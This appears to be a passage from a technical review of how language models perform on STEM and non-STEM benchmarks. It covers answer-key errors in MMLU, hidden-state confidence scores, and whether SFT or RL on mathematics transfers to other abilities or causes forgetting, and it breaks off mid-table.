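Business is the only non-STEM discipline above 2,300 tokens, and it uses more tokens than mathematics. The figure for mathematics may be low because the model skipped its thinking phase on 30 percent of the hard mathematics questions. Token counts also include repetition and hesitation, so they cannot show that an engineering question has six times as many steps as a law question.

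Wang, Li and colleagues interfered with models in two ways to test how much they rely on recalled facts. They planted a false memory by fine-tuning a model to associate a particular question with a wrong answer. Separately, they added a misleading hint to the model's reasoning, such as a claim that a reliable expert favoured option B. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly. Both methods changed fewer answers in mathematics and logic than in other fields.

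They conclude that models work out mathematical answers instead of retrieving them. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't measure how much of an answer comes from memory. A model can check a planted answer to a sum by redoing the sum, but it has little to check a planted date against.

Question length is a poor way to tell STEM from non-STEM questions. MMLU's professional law questions often describe a dispute in a long paragraph, and many of its high-school history questions quote a historical document. But professional medicine questions also include long case histories, and many questions in marketing or world religions are a single sentence. If a system does badly on law, a researcher can check whether length is the cause by comparing its results on short and long law questions.

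### Differences inside the model

Furuya and Tanimura measured changes in a model's hidden states, the numbers that each of its layers produces for every token, with a score called StALT:

StALT = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σ*ₜ* Σ*ₗ* *w*(*t*, *l*) · ‖*h*(*t*, *l*) − *h*(*t* − 1, *l*)‖

Here *h*(*t*, *l*) is the hidden state at token *t* and layer *l*, and *T* is the number of tokens in the response. The weights *w* sum to 1 at each token and are largest for the layers that change the state most. Calculating the score requires no training and no answer key.

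In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, the hidden states moved more during correct answers than during incorrect ones. The difference was largest in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and much smaller in history and law. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, the difference was small in every subject.

Furuya and Tanimura then used StALT and other scores to predict which answers were correct. These are the AUROC values for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, where 0.5 is guessing:

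| Score | STEM | Non-STEM |
|---|---|---|
| StALT | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Response length (shorter counts as more confident) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Probability of the chosen tokens | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| CoE-C, an older hidden-state score | 0.42 | 0.61 |

StALT is the best of the four on STEM questions, but simple token probability beats it on non-STEM questions. CoE-C is an example of concept shift. Correct answers tend to have lower CoE-C scores than incorrect ones on STEM questions, but higher scores on non-STEM questions. A researcher with only STEM questions would treat a low score as a sign of correctness. That would give an AUROC of 0.58 on STEM but 0.39 on non-STEM, which is worse than guessing.

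Furuya and Tanimura interpret StALT as a sign of internal reasoning, which would explain why it works less well where answers depend on recall. Some of their results don't fit this explanation well. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's AUROC was only 0.69, almost the same as on non-STEM questions. With gpt-oss-20b, another reasoning model, StALT was close to guessing on both groups, at 0.53 for STEM and 0.56 for non-STEM. The Qwen3 models do show a difference between subjects, but it doesn't extend to every STEM dataset or to gpt-oss-20b.

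### Errors in the answer key

A wrong answer key can lower a score even when the model has learned the subject perfectly. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each MMLU subject, and estimated that 6.49 percent of the whole benchmark contains errors. They counted unclear questions and options as well as wrong keys. Weighting their results by the size of each subject gives these rates:

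| Group | Questions with errors |
|---|---|
| STEM | 3.9% |
| Humanities | 8.5% |
| Humanities without professional law | 4.0% |
| Social sciences | 3.8% |
| Other | 8.7% |
| Other without virology | 6.0% |

Humanities questions appear to contain errors twice as often as STEM questions, almost entirely because of professional law. The experts found errors in 18 of the 100 professional law questions sampled, give or take about 7 or 8 percentage points. College chemistry, the worst STEM subject, had 25.

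The kinds of error also differ. In college chemistry, 21 of the 25 faulty questions had the wrong option marked as correct, often because of mistakes in copying questions from their source. In law, 11 of the 18 faulty questions had more than one correct answer, and only 2 had the wrong option marked. A chemist who answered every question correctly would lose about 21 points, but a lawyer who did the same would lose far fewer, since the marked option may be one of the correct ones.

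Model scores fit this pattern. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions, GPT-4o's score rose from 61 to 71 percent in college chemistry and from 60 to 91 percent in virology, but fell from 72 to 70 percent in professional law. They suggest that models do well on the faulty law questions because the models memorised those questions in pretraining. A simpler explanation for at least some of these cases is that the questions have several correct answers.

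Experts also disagree more about errors in some subjects than in others. Gema and colleagues measured agreement between three experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.96 in formal logic and 0.92 in college chemistry, but 0.73 in logical fallacies, 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Formal logic belongs to the humanities and virology is a science, so agreement seems to depend on whether a subject has formal rules for settling an answer more than on whether it is a STEM subject, though this is based on only five subjects.

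### What the label captures

The label "non-STEM" is a good guide to some of these differences and a poor guide to others.

| Difference | How well the label tracks it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Need for calculation | Well | Accounting and business need it; anatomy does not |
| Length of reasoning | Well | Business |
| Reliance on recalled facts | Fairly well | Anatomy and much of biology rely on recall |
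| Signs that an answer is correct | Depends on the model | gpt-oss-20b shows little difference on StALT |
| Errors in the answer key | Poorly | Law, virology and college chemistry stand out within their groups |
| Question length | Poorly | Varies widely within both groups |

STEM and non-STEM questions usually differ in both subject matter and the amount of calculation they require, so a single non-STEM average can't separate the two effects. Comparing physics, anatomy, accounting and history could. Physics and anatomy are both sciences, but anatomy requires little calculation. Accounting requires calculation but isn't a science, and history is not a science and requires little calculation. If training on physics improves scores on accounting but not anatomy, the model has probably become better at calculation. If it improves scores on anatomy but not accounting, scientific knowledge is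 the more likely explanation. If history scores also improve, that would suggest a more general change, such as better handling of multiple-choice questions.

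## Training language models on mathematics, science or medicine alone

Training on one STEM subject can raise a model's scores in some other areas and lower them in others. Huan and colleagues studied this for mathematics by testing more than 20 published reasoning models and by training one model, by SFT and by RL, on the same mathematics problems.

### An audit of published models

Huan and colleagues used twelve benchmarks in three groups:

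| Group | Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024, AIME 2025 | Short-answer competition papers, 30 problems each |
| | MATH500, OlympiadBench | Competition problems |
| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry |
| | LiveCodeBench | Programming |
| | ACPBench | Planning |
| | HeadQA | Exams for healthcare specialists |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA | Conversation about a passage |
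| | MC-TACO | Common sense about time |
| | IFEval | Following checkable instructions, such as a required format |
| | HaluEval | Telling factual text from fabricated text |

None of these covers law, history or philosophy. HeadQA includes psychology questions, but the paper gives a single score for the whole exam.

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index based on relative gains, meaning changes divided by the starting score. Averaging these gains over a group of benchmarks gives Δ*R*, and the index is:

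TI(group) = 100 × Δ*R*(group) / Δ*R*(mathematics)

An index of 50 means that the group's average relative gain was half that in mathematics. A negative index means that the group got worse while mathematics improved.

All nine SFT models listed in the paper have a negative index on the non-reasoning group, while five of the six RL models have a positive one. Every model except one SFT model has a positive index on the "other reasoning" group. Huan and colleagues conclude that training method predicts transfer more consistently than model size or family does.

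The models also differ in their starting points, which weakens that conclusion. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, already trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. All six RL models began with pretraining only, so they had less of this ability to lose. OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, fell from 80.0 to 47.7 percent on IFEval, while SimpleRL-7B, an RL model from the same family, rose from 47.4 to 48.4 percent. Only OpenThinker2-7B appears to have lost ability, but the two models' final scores are less than a point apart.

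The index can also be misleading when a starting score is close to zero. The highest non-reasoning index in the audit, 104.5, belongs to a small RL model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 percent and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1 percent, but its other two scores fell, and its average over the four benchmarks dropped by just under 0.1 points. A Llama model with an index of 76.1 had no change in its average score.

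Large losses can also produce a small index. DAPO-Qwen-32B, the only RL model with a negative non-reasoning index, lost 24.0 points on IFEval and 26.6 on HaluEval, but its index is only −6.8 because its relative gain in mathematics was so large.

### The same problems with two training methods

In the controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues started all three training runs from the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and used the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. In one SFT run, the model imitated solutions that the larger Qwen3-32B had written in thinking mode, reasoning at length before answering. In the other, it imitated solutions written with thinking mode off. In the RL run, the model made 16 attempts at each problem. Each run went through the problems about one and a half times.

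These are the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
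| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on all twelve benchmarks, though its 0.8-point gain on IFEval is too small to mean much. The thinking SFT model learned nearly as much mathematics but got worse on seven benchmarks, including OlympiadBench. Its average on the non-reasoning benchmarks fell from 45.7 to 21.1 percent, while the RL model's rose to 53.2.

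The two methods had similar effects in science. On GPQA-Diamond, the thinking SFT model gained 13.3 points and the RL model gained 15.1. On HeadQA, the test closest to medicine, the SFT model lost 2.8 points and the RL model gained 2.6.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, so some of the damage from SFT may come from its larger updates. Equal rates would not have made the comparison fair either, because the two methods use updates differently.

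Results from a second pair of models suggest that narrow subject matter was not the only cause. Both models were trained from Qwen3-14B-Base on General-Reasoner's 232,000 questions, which include chemistry and business. The SFT version still fell to 31.7 percent on IFEval, while the RL version reached 72.0 percent. But both lost more than 16 points on MC-TACO.

### Recomputing the index

The indices for the three controlled runs can be checked against the table of scores. The RL model's relative gains in mathematics were 3.28 and 3.09 on the two AIME papers, 0.45 on MATH500 and 0.21 on OlympiadBench, an average of 1.76. Its relative gains on the non-reasoning group were 1.82 on CoQA, 0.14 on HaluEval, 0.09 on MC-TACO and 0.01 on IFEval, an average of 0.52. The second average as a percentage of the first, before rounding, gives the published index of 29.3.

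CoQA accounts for 88 percent of the non-reasoning total, and without it the index falls to 4.6. ACPBench has a similar effect on the other group because its starting score was 10.7, so a gain of 54.7 points is a relative gain of 511 percent.

| Run | Other reasoning, published | Other reasoning, recomputed | Without ACPBench | Non-reasoning, published | Without CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
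| SFT, thinking | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 | −41.2 | −37.4 |
| SFT, non-thinking | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 | −250.2 | −246.7 |

Two of the published figures do not follow from the published scores. The 68.6 for the thinking SFT model equals its ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. With the correct figures, this SFT model transfers slightly better to other reasoning than the RL model. If ACPBench is excluded, the RL model again transfers better, and the SFT model shows no transfer.

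The index also exaggerates the losses of models that learned little mathematics, because it divides those losses by the gain in mathematics. The non-thinking SFT model lost an average of 16.6 points on the non-reasoning group, less than the thinking model's 24.5, but its index is six times as bad. Changes in percentage points avoid all of these problems.

### A replication with Qwen and Gemma

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reused Huan and colleagues' mathematics data. They trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. For SFT, they trained both models on about 40,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B.

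Fourteen of their 18 benchmarks are outside mathematics. Among the new ones, CodeContests and DELTA test programming, ToolUse tests the use of software tools, and Science contains scientific questions. WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest measure how accurately a model refuses harmful requests. The table gives starting scores in percent and changes in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma before | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
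|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | +12.2 | +11.9 | 80.9 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | +48.7 | +18.8 | 25.9 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.0 | +34.7 | +11.2 | 17.4 | +6.5 | +4.4 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 11.4 | +9.9 | +6.3 | 14.0 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | −10.6 | +5.9 | 30.5 | −21.6 | +0.3 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 | −9.1 | +2.6 | 24.4 | −17.5 | −3.4 |
| DELTA | 11.4 | −8.4 | −0.2 | 9.6 | −9.1 | +4.3 |
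| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | +13.7 | +4.9 | 38.1 | −5.3 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | +7.5 | +11.8 | 69.3 | −19.7 | −4.3 |
| HeadQA | 36.1 | +0.3 | +0.9 | 39.2 | −4.9 | −0.5 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | −26.8 | −8.2 | 43.3 | −34.0 | +9.3 |
| Science | 42.2 | −42.2 | +4.2 | 36.7 | −36.7 | −4.2 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | −10.2 | +41.8 | 52.3 | −50.7 | +26.3 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | −44.2 | −6.6 | 69.3 | −45.4 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | −35.8 | −6.7 | 61.2 | −61.2 | −1.0 |
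| MC-TACO | 50.0 | +16.7 | +13.5 | 76.5 | −9.1 | −8.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 29.4 | −25.5 | −8.4 | 27.3 | −21.1 | −1.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 74.0 | −49.5 | −7.7 | 77.1 | −28.2 | −1.2 |

Cheng and colleagues measured a score of 54.3 percent on ACPBench for the untrained Qwen model, compared with 10.7 percent in the earlier study. They used each model's own chat format and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, which may have made the untrained model's answers easier to grade. Most of the large planning gain in the earlier study therefore seems to come from how its researchers tested the untrained model.

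Their scores can also be used to test the Transferability Index a second time, with OMEGA in place of OlympiadBench. For the Qwen RL model, the index for other reasoning is about 20, far below 84 but close to the 15 calculated from Huan and colleagues' scores without ACPBench. The non-reasoning index is about 125 with CoQA and −1 without it.

After RL on the same problems, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Some of these differences are tiny, but on MC-TACO Qwen gained 13.5 points and Gemma lost 8.4, and on ToolUse Qwen lost 8.2 and Gemma gained 9.3. Gemma also improved much less at mathematics. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment cannot show whether the model family or the starting point caused the differences.

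Qwen's RL model followed instructions less well after training, and its IFEval score fell from 66.2 to 59.6 percent. It also became less accurate at refusing harmful requests. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the RL data, the CodeContests score rose to 30.2 percent, but the IFEval score fell further, to 56.7 percent.

Averages over the 14 benchmarks show how much depends on CoQA:

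| Run | Average change, 14 benchmarks | Without CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, RL | +3.4 | +0.5 |
| Gemma, RL | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Qwen, SFT | −16.0 | −16.5 |
| Gemma, SFT | −26.0 | −24.1 |

CoQA is unusual because Cheng and colleagues scored answers by how closely their wording overlaps with a short reference answer, so a correct but long-winded answer scores badly. The untrained Qwen model's score of 11.8 percent probably reflects the form of its answers as much as its understanding, and RL may mainly have made those answers shorter or cleaner.

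### Scores too low to be forgetting

Several SFT scores are so low that loss of knowledge cannot explain them. After SFT, Qwen scored 0.0 percent on Science but 56.1 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Cheng and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens on Science and 32,768 on GPQA-Diamond. A model that had learned to reason at length could easily have reached the Science limit before giving an answer.

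Huan and colleagues also tested the finished Qwen3-14B, which its developers had trained for general use, with thinking mode on and off, using the same weights. With thinking on, the model scored 5.5 percent on HaluEval, 2.6 on CoQA and 42.9 on IFEval. With thinking off, it scored 70.7, 44.1 and 90.5. The thinking SFT model's scores (2.3, 1.7 and 42.3) are close to those of the finished model with thinking on, so much of its apparent forgetting may come from answering in a form that the tests don't score properly.

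That habit still matters to users. Huan and colleagues asked their models to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email. The RL model did both. The SFT model discussed the request repetitively for more than 3,000 tokens and was still discussing the instructions when its output ended. A user who wanted the email would count this as a failure, even if the model could write one under a different prompt.

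Long reasoning doesn't explain all the losses, because the non-thinking SFT model also scored 3.3 percent on HaluEval and 41.4 on IFEval. The two studies disagree on MC-TACO, where the SFT model lost 29.5 points in the first and gained 16.7 in the second, although both used the same starting model and teacher.

### What survives of "RL transfers, SFT forgets"

RL's advantage over SFT was largely consistent across the two studies. Huan and colleagues' RL model beat the thinking SFT model on seven of eight benchmarks outside mathematics. In Cheng and colleagues' study, RL did better in 26 of 28 comparisons across both models.

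Less learning cannot fully explain why RL disturbed the models less than SFT did. In the first study, RL and thinking SFT reached similar mathematics scores, but RL was still far better outside mathematics. Less learning may be part of the explanation in the second study, where Qwen gained 18.8 points on AIME 2024 from RL and 48.7 from SFT.

The claim that RL on mathematics improves other abilities is less well supported. Qwen improved on science, programming and planning in both studies, but Gemma did not improve on science or planning. Without CoQA, the average effect outside mathematics is close to zero for both models.

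Whether SFT causes forgetting depends on what the test measures. In both studies, SFT severely damaged instruction following but raised Qwen's GPQA-Diamond score, by 13.3 points in one study and 13.7 in the other. This is one of the best-replicated gains in either paper. Gemma's score on the same test fell by 5.3 points after it was trained to imitate the same teacher.

These results do not establish how such training affects performance in the humanities or law. Cheng and colleagues' wider set of benchmarks adds programming, tool use, science and safety, but does not test legal, historical or philosophical knowledge. A model that gets worse at following instructions may still answer a multiple-choice law question correctly, and one that gets better at conversation may not improve on history questions.

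### Training on mathematics or medicine

*X-REASONER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared RL training on mathematics questions alone with RL training on MedQA alone, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Both versions started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that accepts images as well as text, but were trained only on text.

| Test | Before training | RL on mathematics | RL on medicine |
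|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro health | 47.8 | 50.7 | 53.6 |
| OmniMedVQA (medical images) | 57.4 | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.0 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 24.7 | 28.1 | 26.2 |

On the health questions, the model trained on mathematics scored 2.9 points higher than the base model, and the one trained on medicine scored 5.8 points higher. The gain from mathematics and the gap between the two trained models are each about 24 questions, and chance could account for part of each.

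Liu and colleagues call mathematics an "anchor domain" because training on it helped with medicine, while medical training did not consistently help with mathematics. The evidence for this asymmetry is weak. Medical training raised the MathVision score by 1.5 points. It left the GSM8K score almost unchanged, but that score had little room to improve at 86 percent.

They suggest that mathematics transfers because it encourages long, structured reasoning. The model trained on mathematics did write more on the health questions, averaging 166 words compared with 105 before training. But the model trained on medicine averaged only 87 words and did better, so improving on these questions did not require longer reasoning.

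The same team also used SFT on MedQA, with solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. At first this raised the health score only from 47.8 to 49.0 percent, which would have suggested almost no transfer from one medical test to another. The gain was small because the model failed to stop thinking on about 17 percent of questions. Liu and colleagues then inserted a marker that ends the thinking once it reaches a set length, and the score rose to 54.2 percent, about as much as RL on medicine had raised it.

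The paper's closest experiment to training on science alone was supervised fine-tuning on OpenThoughts, a collection of 114,000 mathematics, programming and science questions with worked solutions. This raised the MedQA score from 50.5 to 55.2 percent. Training on the same collection without the written reasoning raised it less, from 49.3 to 52.1 percent.

SFT caused no visible forgetting in these experiments, which seems to contradict the results for Qwen3 and Gemma. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Liu and colleagues tested on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and they note that they did not test conversation or instruction following, where the other studies found the largest losses.

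### Results on MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Three studies tested models on a whole benchmark that includes law, history, philosophy and psychology. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics raised the MMLU-Pro score from 47.6 to 50.3 percent, SFT on OpenThoughts raised it to 50.4 percent, and SFT followed by RL raised it to 53.3 percent.

These totals are weak evidence about performance in non-STEM subjects. The six categories usually counted as STEM make up 49 percent of MMLU-Pro, so a 5.5-point improvement in those categories alone would produce the whole 2.7-point gain from RL. Law, history and philosophy make up 16 percent, so a 5-point fall in all three would lower the total by only 0.8 points.

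The total also depends on the RL method. In *Listwise Policy Optimization*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with several RL methods, which differ in how strongly they reward one attempt over another. On six mathematics benchmarks, all the trained models had average scores within about 3 points of each other. The six models they tested on MMLU-Pro scored between 49.8 and 58.5 percent. MaxRL produced the lowest MMLU-Pro score, even though its mathematics average was in the middle of the range.

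Qu and colleagues do not give the untrained model's MMLU-Pro score, so it is unclear whether any of the methods raised or lowered it. Some of the spread in scores may again come from the form of the answers. The MaxRL model scored only 22.5 percent on ARC-Challenge, a four-option school science test where guessing would give 25 percent. A model that gets half of MMLU-Pro right should do much better.

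MMLU gives a clearer result because less than a quarter of its questions are on STEM subjects. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on mathematics problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts. In their own method, a stronger model edits each wrong solution as little as possible to make it correct. Training then makes the corrections more likely and the original mistakes less likely.

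They compared this with four other methods. SPOT also makes small corrections, but only once, before training starts. SODA uses SFT on the stronger model's corrections and then teaches the model to prefer the stronger model's answers to its own. OPD adjusts each token of the model's own attempts towards what the stronger model would have written. GRPO is a standard form of RL. The table shows the change in percentage points from the untrained model, which scored 70.9 percent on MATH-500 and 70.2 percent on MMLU.

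| Training method | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Projected distillation, stronger model of another family | +4.1 | +6.3 |
| Projected distillation, Qwen3-32B | −9.3 | +2.2 |
| SODA | −11.9 | +6.4 |
| SPOT | −19.5 | +4.7 |
| GRPO | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| OPD | −1.7 | −2.5 |

Some of the 6.3-point gain almost certainly came from outside STEM. The STEM group is so small that it would have had to improve by 28 points to produce the gain alone. Even if it had improved by 15 points, a large rise, the other groups would have gained 3.8 points on average.

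SODA and SPOT made the model worse at ordinary competition mathematics but better on MMLU, so learning more mathematics cannot explain their gains. A more general change, such as better handling of multiple-choice questions, could explain them. GRPO's flat score is weak evidence that RL protects other abilities, because the model solved so few of these problems that it rarely received a reward. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

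None of the five studies gives separate scores for law, history, philosophy or psychology. Liu, Qu, Deshmukh and their colleagues could report these scores without further training, because their models have already answered the questions and both benchmarks label every question by subject.

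## Why narrow training helps some subjects and harms others

Researchers have two main explanations for why training on the same mathematics problems can improve one ability and damage another. The first is drift. SFT moves a model further from its starting point than RL does, so it disrupts more of the model's existing abilities. The second is strategy selection. Training changes which methods the model prefers, and a method that works in mathematics may or may not work in law.

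### Measuring drift

The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two sets of probabilities for the same outcomes:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

The divergence is zero when *p* and *q* are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose a base model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the trained model from the base model is then 0.37. The order of *p* and *q* matters, since swapping them gives 0.51.

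Huan and colleagues compared their trained models with Qwen3-14B-Base in this way. They also checked how highly the base model ranked each token that the trained models wrote.

| Measure | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on MATH-500 | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL divergence on IFEval | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Average shift in token rank | 10.6 | 0.98 |

SFT's divergence was about four times RL's on mathematics and 15 times RL's on instruction following, so the difference was larger outside the training subject. When asked for the resignation email, the thinking SFT model wrote 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked lower, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", while the RL model wrote 14 such tokens. This is partly because the SFT model's answer was far longer.

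Drift inside the model is harder to interpret, because a large internal change is not necessarily harmful. Huan and colleagues reduced the hidden states at each layer to the two directions in which they vary most, and measured how far the average position moved. On mathematics it moved 8.5 units after RL and about 20 after either kind of SFT. On the non-reasoning benchmarks it moved 36.9 units after RL and 38.2 after thinking SFT, although RL raised the average score there and thinking SFT cut it by more than half. Non-thinking SFT moved it 113.7 units but did less damage than thinking SFT. The finished Qwen3-14B with thinking off moved furthest, 129.8 units, and it is much better than the base model at conversation and following instructions.

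### Why RL drifts less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and measured forgetting on six other benchmarks, including MMLU. It trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs SFT and RL could reach between performance on the new task and forgetting. RL still caused less forgetting, so a badly chosen learning rate probably does not fully explain the difference.

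Their explanation is that RL learns from answers the model has just written itself, known as on-policy data. Training can only make an answer more likely if the model already produces it sometimes. They proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under some simplifying conditions, this kind of RL ends at

π† = the policy π that minimises KL(π ‖ π₀) among those that are always correct

where a policy is a set of answer probabilities and π₀ is the starting policy. RL finds the fully correct policy closest to where it began.

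They tested the idea on a small image classifier that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the classifier starts with probabilities of 0.6 for "4", 0.2 for "8" and 0.2 for odd digits. RL would remove the odd digits and scale up the other two in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a divergence of 0.22. SFT on labels that mark every even digit as "8" would also lead to a perfect score, but with a divergence of 1.61.

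In this setting, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so SFT doesn't have to cause forgetting. RL trains on on-policy data, meaning the model's own answers, and also pushes the model away from wrong answers. The researchers separated the effects of these two features on chemistry questions. A method that used only the model's own correct answers behaved like ordinary RL, while one that used wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT.

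*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with larger models. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on MMLU questions, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. RL raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference in most of the paper's experiments.

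One of their results does not fit the theory neatly. SFT on correct answers collected once from the starting model caused severe forgetting, even though in theory it trains the model towards the same nearby policy that RL finds. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented this. The theory assumes unlimited samples, whereas repeated training on a fixed set can push a model well past the policy that the samples came from.

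### How well drift predicts forgetting

Curves based on KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71 percent in language models. Changes in the digit classifier's weights explained only 34 to 58 percent, and changes in its activations 52 to 55 percent, which fits the mixed results Huan and colleagues got from hidden states.

In later experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between the two after training on one dataset. But after training on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, models that had drifted further often lost less of their ability to follow instructions. Each correlation rests on only six training runs, so these results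 cast doubt on the link but do not refute it.

The choice of questions used to measure drift may explain some of the disagreement. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task because nobody can list everything a model could already do. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the amount of drift on the old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. Keeping drift small on the new task protects the old one only if the two sets of questions are similar, so low drift on mathematics questions guarantees little about performance on history questions.

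Shenfeld and colleagues also say they have no mechanism to explain why drift on a new task should damage old abilities. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, a small Qwen model trained on science questions learned faster with SFT than with RL, but SFT disrupted more of the internal circuits behind the model's earlier abilities.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested Huan and colleagues' models, and smaller ones trained in the same way, on five separate skills: calculating, listing every case, simulating a process, retrieving facts and finding errors. RL changed the skills fairly evenly. SFT on mathematics sharply improved some skills and worsened others. Even on mathematics questions, the 14-billion-parameter SFT model did worse than the base model at calculation, simulation and especially fact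 retrieval. A loss in fact retrieval would matter in history or law, but the fact-retrieval test on these questions used named theorems, not historical facts.

The rise in error-finding may partly reflect writing style. A model got credit only if it gave the right answer and explicitly checked itself, with a phrase such as "wait, let's recheck". SFT had trained these models to imitate a teacher that writes this way.

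Bai and colleagues also report that SFT and RL changed the weights by almost the same total amount, and conclude that the training objective matters more than the size of the change. This similarity is suspicious because SFT used a much higher learning rate. Comparing all three models with the wrong starting weights could produce it. Their finding about separate skills doesn't depend on this measurement, and it shows that the drift explanation is incomplete, because a single measure of distance can't predict which skills will improve and which will decline.

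### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues developed a theory that does predict a direction. In their model, answering a question *x* takes two steps. The language model first picks a strategy *z* with probability π(*z* | *x*), and then uses it to produce an answer *y*:

π(*z*, *y* | *x*) = π(*z* | *x*) · π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Each question *x* has a set of valid strategies, *M*(*x*), that can lead to a correct answer. RL on mathematics makes the model more likely to use the valid strategies for each training problem. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, this training also changes which strategies it uses on a law question.

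The size of that change depends on how similar the two questions look to the model. Each question has a list of numerical features, φ(*x*), and the overlap between a new question *x*′ and a training problem *xᵢ* is

*c*(*x*′, *xᵢ*) = ⟨φ(*x*′), φ(*xᵢ*)⟩ / ‖φ(*xᵢ*)‖²

An overlap of 0 means that training on the problem has no effect on the new question, and an overlap of 1 means that it has its full effect. After *t* steps of training, the theorem gives

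π*ₜ*(*z* | *x*′) ∝ π₀(*z* | *x*′) · Π*ᵢ* [π*ₜ*(*z* | *xᵢ*) / π₀(*z* | *xᵢ*)]^*c*(*x*′, *xᵢ*)

After training, the model's preference for each strategy on the law question equals its original preference multiplied by one factor for each training problem. Each factor is how many times larger or smaller the preference for that strategy became on that problem, raised to the power of the overlap.

If training continues until it converges, only the strategies with the most total support survive. The support for a strategy is the sum of the overlaps with all the training problems where it is valid. Writing *S* for the surviving set and *M* for the valid strategies on the new question, the chance of picking a valid one becomes

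π₀(*S* ∩ *M*) / π₀(*S*)

Suppose that on a law question the base model uses calculation with probability 0.2, elimination of wrong options with probability 0.5 and recall of the legal rule with probability 0.3. Elimination and recall are valid, so the chance of a valid strategy starts at 0.8. The last column shows how much the choice of strategy differs from the base model's.

| Strategies that training favours | Chance of a valid strategy | KL divergence from base |
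|---|---|---|
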